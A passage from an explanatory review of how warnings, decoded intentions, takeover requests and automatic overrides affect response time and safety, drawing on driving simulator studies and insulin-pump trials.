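Training with stimulation has a much smaller effect. In Kasahara, Takada and colleagues' *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time* (2021), people reacted 8.1 ms faster after the device was removed if the training had preserved their sense of agency. On the balancing rig, reacting 8 ms faster would prevent about one crash in a hundred. The result is interesting as evidence about learning, but it does almost nothing to solve the timing problem.

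All of this works best when the right response is known in advance and the person wants to make it. The device in the 2019 demonstration reacts to the signal, so it would move the hand even if the person had decided to hold still. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of earlier muscle stimulation in *myo action*, pointing out that such systems force a single outcome even if the user has decided not to hit. Their alternative reads the muscle's electrical activity and speeds up a movement only once the person has started to make it.

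In *Primed Action*, from the same laboratory, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) instead use magnetic stimulation of the brain to speed up reactions while preserving agency. They suggest applications such as sports training in virtual reality. Neither method can correct a person who intends the wrong thing.

### Reading an intention from the brain

Brain activity precedes movement, so a computer that recognised the intention to act could start the action before the hand or foot does. The computer scientist Stefan Haufe and others tried this for emergency braking, using electrodes on the driver's scalp. *The Brain Is Faster than the Hand in Split-Second Intentions to Respond* (Callan, Terzibas and colleagues, 2016) reports that these experiments detected the intention to brake about 130 ms before the driver responded, both in simulators and in real driving. At 30 metres per second, braking that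 much earlier shortens the stopping distance by about 4 metres.

Callan and colleagues tried the same idea for flying. Seven people, five of them glider pilots, flew a simulated fighter while a scanner measured their brains' magnetic fields. At unpredictable moments, the simulator forced the nose down for 200 ms, and they had to pull back on the stick.

The researchers trained the decoder using level flight over the sea. Participants sometimes recovered from a dive and sometimes only watched it. This is a sensible comparison because the dive looks the same in both cases, so a decoder that had only learned to recognise the sight of a dive could not tell the two cases apart.

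The harder test was a flight through the Grand Canyon at 1,135 km/h, in which participants were already moving the stick constantly to follow the river. The decoder had never seen data from this task. It responded before the participant's hand in 63% of the dives and raised a false alarm in 14% of the trials without a dive. Counting the dives it missed as no gain, it cut the average response time by 72 ms, from 425 to 353 ms. In the dives it caught, the reduction must have been closer to 115 ms. At that speed, the aircraft travels about 23 metres in 72 ms.

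The researchers ran the decoder on recordings and calculated when it would have acted, so no aircraft recovered any sooner. They estimate that live processing would add only 5 to 7.5 ms, but a live system would also change what the pilot sees and does next.

The false alarms are a bigger problem. Each trial without a dive gave the decoder only about a second to raise one. If it made false alarms at the same rate throughout a flight, it would pull the nose up without cause roughly once every seven seconds. Callan and colleagues suggest that the aircraft's computer could first confirm that a disturbance has occurred, which would add no delay if the check took less than 120 ms.

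If the computer can recognise a disturbance within 120 ms and is already able to recover from it, it could do so without waiting for the decoder, which would act more than 200 ms later on average. The argument for involving the brain is that the pilot remains in charge and the machine only carries out what the pilot has already decided. Whether that is worth the delay depends on how often the pilot would make a better decision than the computer, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure.

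### Speeding up an action and overriding one

The gains in these experiments are real but small compared with the time an override could save. The table applies them to the balancing rig by listing the share of crashes still preventable at each delay after an 800 ms forecast. It makes the generous assumption that each gain would carry over in full from a different task to a disoriented person.

| Response to the forecast | Delay | Crashes still preventable |
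|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 400 ms | 30% |
| Pilot sped up by 72 ms, as in the flight simulation | 328 ms | 39% |
| Pilot sped up by 80 ms, as with muscle stimulation | 320 ms | 40% |
| Pilot sped up by 130 ms, as in the braking experiments | 270 ms | 47% |
| Machine acting at once | 0 ms | 81% |

Even the fastest of these aids would recover only about a third of the difference between a warned pilot and an immediate takeover.

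Systems that act on a decoded intention also help only when the person intends the right action. A driver who sees brake lights and a pilot whose aircraft suddenly noses down both know what to do and need help only because their hand or foot is slow. But a disoriented pilot may be about to push the stick the wrong way, and a system that decoded that intention and acted on it early would make the mistake happen sooner. If the pilot hasn't noticed the danger, there is no intention to decode.

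The braking and flight experiments are therefore not evidence for override, but their false alarms are relevant to it. When the flight decoder misclassifies ordinary steering as a recovery, the aircraft does something the pilot didn't intend, which is a false intervention.

Muscle stimulation comes closer, because the device can move a person who has decided otherwise. People lose the sense of being in control when the device moves them too early, and an override on the balancing rig would have to act even earlier. But the people in the 2019 demonstration wanted to react anyway, so it can't show how a pilot would respond to a machine that opposed a deliberate push.

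The studies with cues are indirect evidence about override, since they show what a warning can achieve. The vibrators are the best argument for continuing to help the person, because they reduced crashes among thoroughly disoriented people by giving information early and continuously. They worked best after training. The arrows and the just-in-time ghost plane appeared only when danger was close, and neither clearly reduced crashes among real people. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results are consistent with people needing more time to react than a late cue gives them.

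Mannan suggests a compromise, much like the ground-collision system for combat aircraft, in which the machine takes control if the pilot isn't following its guidance, and the pilot can take control back. On the balancing rig, if the machine waited 450 ms after the 800 ms forecast to see whether the pilot followed its guidance, only about 25% of crashes would still be preventable. A pilot who responded in 400 ms could prevent more than that.

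## Driving and flight simulator studies

Researchers use driving simulators to test directly how much an earlier warning helps. They stage the same emergency for many drivers and vary only the timing of the alarm.

### Early and late collision warnings

In *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions* (2002), Lee, McGehee and colleagues put 120 drivers in a real car on a moving platform and told them they were there to judge how realistic the simulator felt. Each person made two short trips, one at 35 mph and one at 55 mph, and both times the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop. To distract the drivers, a recorded voice asked them to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit 4 appeared in a rapidly changing display. Pressing the button made the car ahead brake, and other traffic made it hard to steer around that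 car.

A third of the drivers had no warning system, a third got an early warning and a third got a late one. If the car ahead has already stopped, the formula for the timing is

warning distance = 1.5v + v²/(2d) + 2 metres

Here v is the driver's speed, 1.5 seconds is the assumed reaction time, d is the assumed deceleration and 2 metres is the gap left after braking. The early warning was based on gentle braking at 0.40 g (g is the acceleration of gravity), and the late one on braking at 0.75 g. At 55 mph, the early warning would come 116 metres before the obstacle and the late one 80 metres before it, about a second and a half later. In the experiment the car ahead was still slowing down, which makes the formula more complicated. On average, the early alarm came 0.15 seconds after that car began to brake and the late one 1.34 seconds after.

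| | No warning | Late warning | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking events that ended in a collision | 45.5% | 22.5% | 8.8% |
| Average time until the driver released the accelerator | 2.21 s | 2.10 s | 1.35 s |
| Average time from first touching the brake to maximum braking | 1.42 s | 1.74 s | 1.91 s |
| Very late responses, out of about 80 events | 24 | 7 | 3 |

The early warning cut collisions by 80.7%. By coincidence, an immediate response could have prevented the same share of crashes in the balancing rig. The rig's figure is a calculated limit for a response with no delay, while Lee and colleagues measured theirs with people, whose reactions took time. Their drivers also had seconds to respond rather than 800 ms.

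The formula for the late warning assumes constant braking at 0.75 g from the first touch of the pedal, but drivers averaged about 0.6 g and took more than a second to reach maximum braking.

Lee and colleagues also estimate that the early warning reduced the severity of collisions by 96.5%, which is probably too high. They seem to have squared the average impact speed, with every avoided collision counted as zero. Dividing the averages by the collision rates suggests that the drivers who crashed hit the other car at about 10 metres per second, with or without the early warning. The reduction in total impact energy would then be closer to 80%, though this figure is also rough because only about seven early-warning events ended in a collision.

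The late warning halved the number of collisions, although drivers released the accelerator only a tenth of a second earlier on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from the slowest drivers. Lee and colleagues sorted the events into six patterns of response. In the slowest pattern, drivers took 3 seconds on average to release the accelerator and crashed 85% of the time. The late warning cut the number of these events from 24 to 7, an effect that comparing only the averages would mostly miss. The sorting took the outcome into account, so it describes the pattern but doesn't independently test it.

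#### What the alarm changed

The alarm got drivers to look at the road but seems to have done nothing else. Warned drivers did not move their foot to the brake any faster or brake any harder. Those who got the early warning braked more gradually, which should also make them less likely to be hit from behind. In an experiment with 40 more drivers, Lee and colleagues played the alarm at about 65, 75 and 85 decibels and found that loudness had no systematic effect. Making an alarm louder is therefore unlikely to make up for sounding it late. McGehee, Brown and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Warning Timing on Collision Avoidance Behavior*, also found that timing matters when the car ahead is already stopped.

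Lee and colleagues suspect that some drivers ignored the alarm, because 46 of the 88 events in the two least successful patterns included one. But 36 of those 46 alarms were late, and many of these drivers probably responded to a warning that came too late to help them. In the larger of the two patterns, drivers released the accelerator after 2.28 seconds on average, about 0.9 seconds after a typical late alarm, which is an ordinary reaction time.

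The early warning also helped attentive drivers. Lee and colleagues repeated a milder version of the emergency with 20 drivers who had no counting task. Without a warning, 14.2% of their events ended in a collision, compared with 37.9% for distracted drivers. With the early warning, the rates fell to 0.7% and 2.1%. Each group faced only 20 events, so one collision would be 5%, and the smallest figures must come from the statistical model rather than a count. Distraction slowed the response to the alarm from 0.76 to 1.04 seconds, so a monitor that could detect distraction would need to warn a distracted driver roughly 0.3 seconds earlier.

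Every alarm in these experiments was correct, and each driver used the system for only about half an hour. On the road, an early alarm will often sound when the driver is about to brake anyway. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish such unnecessary alarms, which sound in situations that the algorithm considers dangerous but the driver does not, from false alarms, which sound at random and make no sense to the driver. Warning earlier mostly adds unnecessary alarms. Lee and colleagues did not measure how many the early setting would add, so their results show its benefit but not the extent of this drawback.

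### Takeover requests in automated cars

A conditionally automated car drives itself while the person behind the wheel reads or watches a film. When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a takeover request, a warning to someone who isn't driving and may not have their hands free.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the request to take over, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the person brakes, steers or presses a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual conditions ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

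Much of that range comes from differences in how much time people had. Zhang and colleagues quote these averages from an earlier review of 25 studies. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Notice before the car reaches its limit | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

With four more seconds of notice, drivers have only about two more seconds left after taking over. The rows come from different experiments, so the length of notice may not explain all of the difference. But Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within single studies, where drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over when they had more notice.

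Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their position before they take the wheel. Response time therefore varies with the time available, so a designer cannot measure it once and subtract it from any lead time. Response times from a 7-second test include time the driver chose to take, and those from a 3-second test may come from drivers who acted before they understood the situation.

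In 2013, Gold and colleagues compared requests to take control that came 5 and 7 seconds before an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues list this experiment among those in which drivers under time pressure or high mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering hard. According to one review they cite, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate.

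Holding a phone or tablet delayed drivers' responses by an average of 1.33 seconds, whereas a visual task that left the hands free delayed them by only 0.29 seconds. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to requests with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, though few studies made that comparison. Older drivers were not consistently slower, perhaps because they are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

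These effects multiply in the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to all the studies. A typical driver who is looking at a fixed screen when the request sounds in an urgent situation takes 2.15 seconds to respond. Holding the device multiplies that time by 1.26, and having to watch out for other traffic multiplies it by 1.20, bringing it to about 3.25 seconds. Each difficulty therefore adds more time when the response is already slow.

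### Designing for slow responders

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, criticise designers for working with the mean or median takeover time. They asked 26 people to take over from a simulated automated car when nothing was wrong, sometimes while reading a newspaper. Participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 mph, the slowest travelled about 800 metres before taking over. People were slower, and their times varied more, when they were reading. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers suggest that designers consider the whole range of times. Nobody had a reason to hurry, so 25.7 seconds doesn't show how slow that person would be in an emergency.

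Designing for the average takeover time causes problems, as this invented example shows. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses.

| Time allowed for taking over | Drivers who haven't responded yet |
|---|---|
| 2.7 s (the average) | 42% |
| 5.0 s | 5% |
| 6.6 s | 1% |
| 9.2 s | 0.1% |

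If the car gave drivers only the average response time as notice, two in five would not begin to brake or steer in time. Reducing that to one in a thousand requires more than three times as much notice, and even then the slowest of the rest would have only just begun to respond when time ran out.

Real experiments provide little evidence about the bottom rows of such a table. Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed had about 20 participants, and if one response in a hundred is dangerously slow, a study with 20 responses has only an 18% chance of including one. The published averages also leave out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues point out that outliers determine the risk of a collision and that accidents may come from cases as extreme as a sleeping driver, so they decline to recommend a safe amount of notice.

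They did find that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82). If reading raises the average by one second, it probably delays the slowest readers by more than that.

Some drivers won't respond however long the car waits, so the car needs a fallback. In lecture slides on the United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping, Eriksson quotes a requirement that the car perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver fails to take over, starting no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. This delay works if the car can keep driving safely for those 10 seconds, so it suits a planned motorway exit but not an obstacle 5 seconds ahead.

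### Hands on the wheel

Takeover time ends with the driver's first input, which can come well before the driver has control. In a 2013 experiment, Gold and colleagues counted a takeover once the driver had turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10%, and many later studies used the same threshold. A startled driver who grabs the wheel can meet this threshold without knowing what is on the road. Some other studies required only a button press.

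Regaining full control takes much longer. Schwarz, in a paper for a vehicle-safety conference, cites data suggesting that drivers of highly automated cars may take about 15 seconds to get back in control, and as long as 40 seconds before the car is fully stable. The timing margin has to cover everything up to an effective corrective action, so subtracting only 2.72 seconds from the lead time would make many late warnings look early enough. How fully a driver must recover depends on the emergency. A driver who only has to brake in a straight line may succeed long before their steering has settled, but one who has to change lanes in traffic may not.

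Drivers can take over better without reacting sooner, so takeover time alone is an incomplete measure. Autonomous Vehicle International reports a simulator experiment in which 30 drivers took over at 100 km/h with a stopped vehicle in their lane. The automation either handed over the steering all at once or kept guiding the driver back toward the lane with gentle forces on the wheel. The guidance made no difference to takeover time, but drivers who had it swerved less and kept a greater distance behind the stopped vehicle. They also passed it with less room to the side, perhaps because the guidance resisted the lane change they needed.

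### Changing the driver's command

When people can't respond in time, the machine can alter their actions. Drivers in Inagaki's simulator studies resisted a system that blocked their steering, and Chaubey and colleagues note a similar problem with systems that infer the user's goal and help reach it. Users often report losing control when such a system enforces the strategy it has inferred.

Chaubey and colleagues' own controller makes only the smallest change that keeps recovery possible, so it requires no guesswork. It improved trust and perceived control in the user study, and it kept a real robot arm clear of collisions despite disturbances.

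A controller that changes the pilot's command as little as possible at each instant can still intervene abruptly. The linear model of the balancing rig, which was not part of their study, shows how. Suppose the controller checks the joystick every 20 ms, and the chair is at 87% of its recoverable limit when the pilot pushes outward at full strength. The controller allows the push because the chair will still be within the limit at the next check. At that check the chair is at 99.5% of the limit, and the controller has to replace the pilot's push with one in the opposite direction at 92% of full strength.

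A designer could make the override gentler by having the joystick resist earlier, for instance from half of the recoverable limit, so that the pilot could feel the resistance build up and respond to it. But the machine would then make more false interventions, resisting many pushes that the pilot would have corrected in time. The problem is probably smaller in slower tasks, where a controller can build up a correction over many steps. That may be partly why Chaubey and colleagues' participants responded so well.

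Simulations without people can't show how a startled pilot would respond to such a system, or whether pilots would resist it. Uzun and Yildiz tested their system with a mathematical model of a pilot keeping an F-16's nose on target. The model converts every error into a stick movement, with a smooth lag to represent the muscles but no delay for noticing or deciding. It measures workload as the square of the stick command plus the square of its rate of change, so a real pilot who froze with the stick in neutral would have a workload of zero. The simulations can still test whether the controller stays within its limits when the automation is faulty.

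### Surprised drivers and alerted volunteers

In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, collisions fell from 38.3% the first time the car ahead braked to 12.5% the second time. Drivers also released the accelerator 0.44 seconds sooner and spent more of the time looking at the road.

This matters for measuring the value of a warning. The experiment that compared distracted and undistracted drivers gives the figures separately:

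| Collisions | First emergency | Second emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 46.0% | 6.0% |
| Early warning | 3.1% | 0% |

The warning prevented collisions in 43 of every 100 events in the first emergency but only 6 of every 100 in the second, because drivers who expected trouble hardly needed it. A test with volunteers who know what is coming can therefore make a warning look almost useless. These volunteers will also react faster than drivers who are taken by surprise, so a designer who uses their response times will set the alarm too late.

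Even the first emergency may not have completely surprised the participants. In the practice drive, Lee and colleagues had told them that the car ahead would brake and that they should stop behind it. The researchers judged from participants' faces and glances that the later braking surprised them, but drivers on an ordinary commute have had no such practice.

In 92 of the 129 takeover studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, the same people took part in several conditions. Drivers responded about a second faster to their second takeover request than to their first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. The average response time of 2.72 seconds therefore probably underestimates how long a driver would take to respond to the first request in months.

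Researchers can also surprise drivers in a real car. The University of Michigan's *How to warn of impending crashes without annoying drivers?* describes tests in which drivers first braked on instruction, at several strengths. To limit unnecessary alarms, the researchers used these data to calculate an alarm time that falls after most attentive drivers would have braked but still leaves time to avoid a collision. They then tested the alarm on drivers who knew about it and on drivers who didn't know the car had one until it went off.

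### From the simulator to the road

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, compared takeovers in a simulator with takeovers on the road in a Tesla Model S using Autopilot. The distributions of takeover times were strongly correlated, and the researchers concluded that the simulator is a valid tool for studying takeovers.

A strong correlation between simulator and road times doesn't show that the times are equal. If every driver took exactly twice as long on the road as in the simulator, the two distributions would still correlate perfectly, but a designer who relied on the simulator would give drivers half the notice they need. The road test was also modelled only on routine handovers in which drivers were monitoring the car, so it can't confirm the times for people who were reading or for people in an emergency.

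Zhang and colleagues found that the realism of the simulator made no significant difference to takeover time. The averages were 2.67 seconds for desktop simulators, 2.84 for mid-range ones and 2.57 for the most realistic group. That last group contains all the studies in real cars, but these were only five among 45, so the comparison is mostly between simulators.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may respond more slowly in a simulator because nobody can get hurt. Repeated trials make them faster, so nobody knows whether simulators overstate or understate reaction times on the road. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to the road than its size. Earlier warnings will probably prevent more collisions in real traffic, and holding a phone will probably delay a takeover. But the 80.7% reduction and the 2.72-second average come from these experiments, and a manufacturer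 would have to measure both again with surprised drivers in its own cars.

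## Trials of medical devices that forecast minutes ahead

People with type 1 diabetes usually have many minutes to respond before their blood sugar falls to a dangerous level, whereas drivers in the simulator studies had seconds. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and many of them wear a pump that delivers it day and night. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, usually defined as less than 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Severe hypoglycaemia can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. If slow reactions were the only obstacle, a warning 20 or 30 minutes ahead should be enough to prevent hypoglycaemia.

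### How a pump acts on a forecast

Predictive low-glucose suspension is an override. The pump stops its insulin when it forecasts hypoglycaemia, without waiting for the wearer. Basal-IQ, a system from the manufacturer Tandem Diabetes Care, works like this:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes.
2. The pump extends the trend of the last four readings 30 minutes into the future.
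3. If the forecast is below 80 mg/dL, the pump stops delivering insulin.
4. It starts again once the readings begin to rise, or after two hours at most.

Delays in the body take up much of the 30 minutes. The sensor measures sugar in the fluid under the skin, and Buckingham, Wilson and colleagues (2008), in *Duration of nocturnal hypoglycemia before seizures*, put its lag behind the blood at 5 to 18 minutes. With an 18-minute lag, the forecast predicts blood sugar only about 12 minutes ahead. Insulin already delivered also keeps lowering blood sugar for hours after the pump stops.

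An earlier Medtronic pump, the Paradigm Veo, made no forecast. According to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, it sounded an alarm once glucose was low and suspended insulin for up to two hours if the wearer didn't acknowledge the alarm. The wearer had the first chance to act, but hypoglycaemia had already begun, so the pump could only make it less severe.

### What suspension added to ordinary alarms

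*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children* (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports PROLOG, a randomised crossover trial of Basal-IQ at home. The 103 participants, aged 6 to 72, spent three weeks with the system and three weeks with a pump and sensor but no automatic suspension, and 99% completed both periods.

| | Pump and sensor | With predictive suspension |
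|---|---|---|
| Mean time below 70 mg/dL | 4.5% (65 min a day) | 3.1% (45 min a day) |
| Median time below 70 mg/dL | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean glucose | 159 mg/dL | 159 mg/dL |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 33% | 32% |

Mean time in hypoglycaemia, the trial's main outcome, fell by 31%, or about 20 minutes a day. The medians differed less, so people who had a lot of hypoglycaemia probably accounted for much of the reduction. High blood sugar did not increase, although the pump was off for an average of 104 minutes a day, about five minutes for every minute of hypoglycaemia avoided.

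The comparison period also had warnings, because both periods used the Dexcom G5 sensor, which can sound an alert when glucose drops below a set level. *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance* (Puhr, Derdzinski and colleagues, 2019) explains that the G5 had no predictive alert and that the next model introduced one. The 31% is therefore roughly what acting on a forecast added to ordinary low-glucose alarms.

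A longer trial suggests where that benefit may come from. In *Reduction in hypoglycemia with the predictive low-Glucose management system*, Abraham, Nicholas and colleagues (2018) followed children and adolescents for six months. Medicine Matters, a medical news site, reports that those with predictive suspension spent 1.4% of the time below 63 mg/dL, compared with 2.6% for those with only a pump and sensor. Both groups improved from baseline, but the group without suspension improved only during the day, while the group with it also improved at night. This pattern would be expected if alarms work mainly for people who are awake.

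Other trials have had similar results. HealthDay's *Predictive Low-Glucose Mgmt Cuts Hypoglycemic Events in T1D* (2017) describes one by Tadej Battelino and colleagues, in which 100 children and adolescents had significantly fewer hypoglycaemic events with suspension switched on than with it off. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of automatic suspension (with and without a forecast), ten of them randomised, with 1,130 participants in total. Manufacturers funded five of the studies and gave in-kind support to three more.

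The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the trials measured time in hypoglycaemia or the number of events, because seizures and unconsciousness are too rare to serve as the outcome. PROLOG recorded one severe event, during the period without suspension, and a single event cannot support a conclusion. PROLOG also took its main result from the same sensor that controlled the pump. If the sensor missed a drop in blood sugar, the pump would not act and the trial would not record the episode.

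### Alarms that sleepers miss

Stanford Medicine's *For slumbering diabetics, a way to detect low blood sugar* (2014) gives the usual figure that patients sleep through about 70% of night alarms. In *Response to nocturnal alarms using a real-time glucose sensor*, Buckingham, Block and colleagues (2005) used an infrared camera to film 20 children and adolescents overnight, each wearing two watch-shaped glucose sensors. The participants woke to 29% of individual alarms, which matches the Stanford figure.

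Counting individual alarms overstates how often participants slept through a warning, because the sensors often sounded several times for the same change in glucose. When the researchers grouped alarms less than 30 minutes apart into one event, participants woke to 66% of events. They also woke in all 11 events where a reference measurement confirmed hypoglycaemia. This is encouraging, but 11 events are too few to rule out much. Even if people slept through one such event in five, they would still wake to 11 in a row about 9% of the time.

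There is time to repeat an alarm in a slow process, but not on the balancing rig. If each alarm independently had a 29% chance of waking someone, three alarms would wake 64% of people. In practice the chances aren't independent, and participants woke to 40% of the first alarms of the night but 28% of later ones. Children aged 4 to 6 responded to 17% of alarms, adolescents to 53% and parents to 37%.

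Of the alarm events, 55% were false, meaning that no reference measurement confirmed high or low glucose. Such alarms disrupt families' sleep. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review of alarm fatigue in young people with diabetes, reports that about 70% of parents and caregivers of children with glucose sensors rated their own sleep as fairly bad or very bad. Worry about the disease itself probably explains some of this poor sleep.

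The worst cases show that a long lead time doesn't guarantee a response. Buckingham's 2008 paper describes four young people who had seizures at night while wearing sensors, after 2.25 to 4 hours of low readings. Three of the sensors had no alarm. The fourth, worn by a 17-year-old, had an alarm that sounded for 2.25 hours without waking her. She wore the pump at her waist under a thick bedcover, and her parents couldn't hear the alarm even in her room until they pulled the cover back.

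Buckingham and colleagues conclude that there is enough time to prevent a seizure if the alarm wakes somebody. They suggest a bedside unit that turns on a light and relays the alarm to the parents' room, which would have helped the 17-year-old. But hypoglycaemia weakens a person's ability to respond to it. In an experiment they cite, researchers lowered the blood sugar of sleeping volunteers, and only 1 of 16 people with type 1 diabetes woke up, compared with 10 of 16 healthy people. If an alarm sounds only once glucose is low, the person may already be impaired, which is a good reason to sound it earlier.

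### A predictive alarm or a predictive suspension

Predictive alarms seem to help. AJMC's *Real-Time CGM With Predictive Alarm Improves Glycemic Control in T1D* covers a small study by Marigliano and colleagues in which adolescents had significantly fewer hypoglycaemic events with an alarm set 20 minutes ahead. Puhr and colleagues, who all worked for the manufacturer Dexcom, studied 1,424 people before and after they switched to a sensor that warns when it forecasts 55 mg/dL or less within 20 minutes. They excluded anyone who had turned the predictive alert off, so the sample lacks the people most annoyed by the alert and can't show how well it works across everyone who receives the device.

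None of these trials used the same forecast to sound an alarm for one group and suspend insulin for another, a comparison that would isolate the value of acting automatically. PROLOG changed two things at once, since the pump acted earlier than the ordinary alarm and needed no action from the wearer. The night-time difference in Abraham's trial suggests that acting without the wearer matters, but people don't always respond to alarms in the daytime either.

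Combining a predictive alarm with automatic insulin suspension can also backfire. According to *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes*, a review of the technology and its limits, people may respond to the alarm by eating carbohydrates when the pump has already suspended insulin, and end up with high blood sugar. Either correction is reasonable alone, so a pump that suspends insulin based on a forecast should notify the wearer that it has done so, or sound an alarm only if the suspension isn't working.

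### Why a mistaken suspension does little harm

A needless suspension leaves the person slightly short of insulin for a while. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* covers 52 suspensions, lasting 41 minutes on average, in ten people who took no extra carbohydrate. In the 35 suspensions that lasted at least 20 minutes and had a clear turning point, glucose rose by about 23 mg/dL, though this varied widely. Missing that much insulin had about the same effect as eating 7 grams of carbohydrate.

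None of the 52 suspensions led to hypoglycaemia, but the researchers had selected suspensions where nobody needed carbohydrate, so this result is weak evidence of how often suspension works. It also doesn't show how many of the suspensions were false interventions, which is hard to measure for any override. The relevant measure of harm from a mistaken suspension is the 23 mg/dL rise in glucose, which is small.

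The cost rule for overrides can be applied here by taking PROLOG's 31% as a very rough estimate of the extra share of failures that suspension prevents compared with alarms alone. If only one suspension in ten were necessary, suspending would still be the better choice as long as a needless suspension did less than about 1/29 of the harm of a hypoglycaemic episode. Needlessly taking control of an aircraft from its pilot could easily do more harm than that.

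Several features make insulin a favourable case:

- The action is brief, and the pump ends it automatically.
- It is reversible, since the pump can resume delivery and the wearer can take extra insulin.
- The safe direction is obvious. When the forecast is low blood sugar, less insulin is right whatever caused the drop.
- A sleeping person isn't doing anything with the pump that the machine could interrupt.

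The harm is small only if the suspension stays short. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, a review of suspension algorithms, warns that a long interruption can cause ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood because the body lacks insulin. It also reports a slight increase in high blood sugar with a pump that suspended only after glucose was already low. The two-hour limit helps keep the harm small, because a faulty sensor that kept reading low could stop the insulin again and again.

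Adding insulin is riskier than stopping it, because nobody can remove a dose once it has been delivered. Newer closed-loop systems such as Tandem's Control-IQ raise and lower the dose automatically. *Glycemic outcomes of use of CLC versus plgs in type 1 diabetes* randomly assigned 109 people to either closed-loop control or predictive suspension for three months. Its main outcome was time with blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL, which is a broader goal than avoiding hypoglycaemia, and a system that can only stop insulin cannot lower high blood sugar.

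### When the longest forecast wasn't the best

In simulation, researchers can rerun the same night with a different monitor, which they can't do with patients. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) did this with simulated insulin systems in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*. Their monitors watch the software that sets the dose, rather than a person, and replace its command if it looks unsafe.

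The researchers simulated 12-hour nights without meals or exercise for 20 virtual patients and injected faults into the software. In the main simulator, about a third of the faults led to dangerously high or low glucose, on average about three hours later. The best monitor followed simple rules, such as not increasing insulin when glucose is low and falling while plenty of insulin is still active. It learned the exact limits for each patient from simulated faults.

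| Monitor | Average lead time | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules fitted to each patient | About 2 hours | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | Longest of all | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | More than 2 hours | 39.0% | 177 |
| Model of the patient's glucose | Less than half an hour | 4.3% | 123 |

Half an hour of lead time was clearly too little, because the body takes hours to respond to insulin, but increasing it beyond two hours didn't help. The decision tree's early warnings came with many false alarms. It raised at least one in 56% of the harmless simulations in one simulator and in 99.7% in the other, compared with 12% and 10% for the rule-based monitor.

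The type of correction probably made those false alarms worse. The system stopped the insulin when a monitor forecast low glucose and delivered the maximum dose when the monitor forecast high glucose. An unnecessary maximum dose can cause hypoglycaemia, which the monitor is meant to prevent. Zhou and colleagues used this fixed dose to keep the comparison fair. A gentler correction would presumably have caused fewer new hazards, though they don't break those hazards down by type.

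The monitors differed in more than lead time. The rules identify whether glucose is heading too high or too low, whereas the learned monitors originally reported only that a command was unsafe. The learned monitors missed more hazards when the researchers retrained them to identify the hazard as well. The experiment is good evidence that a longer forecast can come with worse results, but it doesn't show how much of the 14-point gap in prevention came from false alarms. All of the monitors also received correct glucose readings, which real sensors don't always provide.

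A second simulated monitor matches the strength of its correction to the severity of the forecast. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, trained a network to forecast a range of possible glucose levels over the next 30 minutes. Their controller cuts the steady insulin dose by 20% if the worst case is mildly low and stops it entirely only if the worst case is severely low, so a mistaken forecast of mildly low glucose has very little effect.

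In virtual adults, using the worst-case forecast instead of the average one increased the average warning from 1.2 to 23 minutes and improved accuracy. In virtual adolescents, the warning increased from 9.2 to 23.1 minutes, but accuracy fell slightly. Over a simulated week, the number of hazards dropped significantly only in adults, although all three age groups, including children, spent more time in the healthy range. Some of that improvement may not have come from avoiding hazards, because the new controller could also give mealtime insulin before the meal and the old one couldn't.

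### An alarm for an anaesthetist

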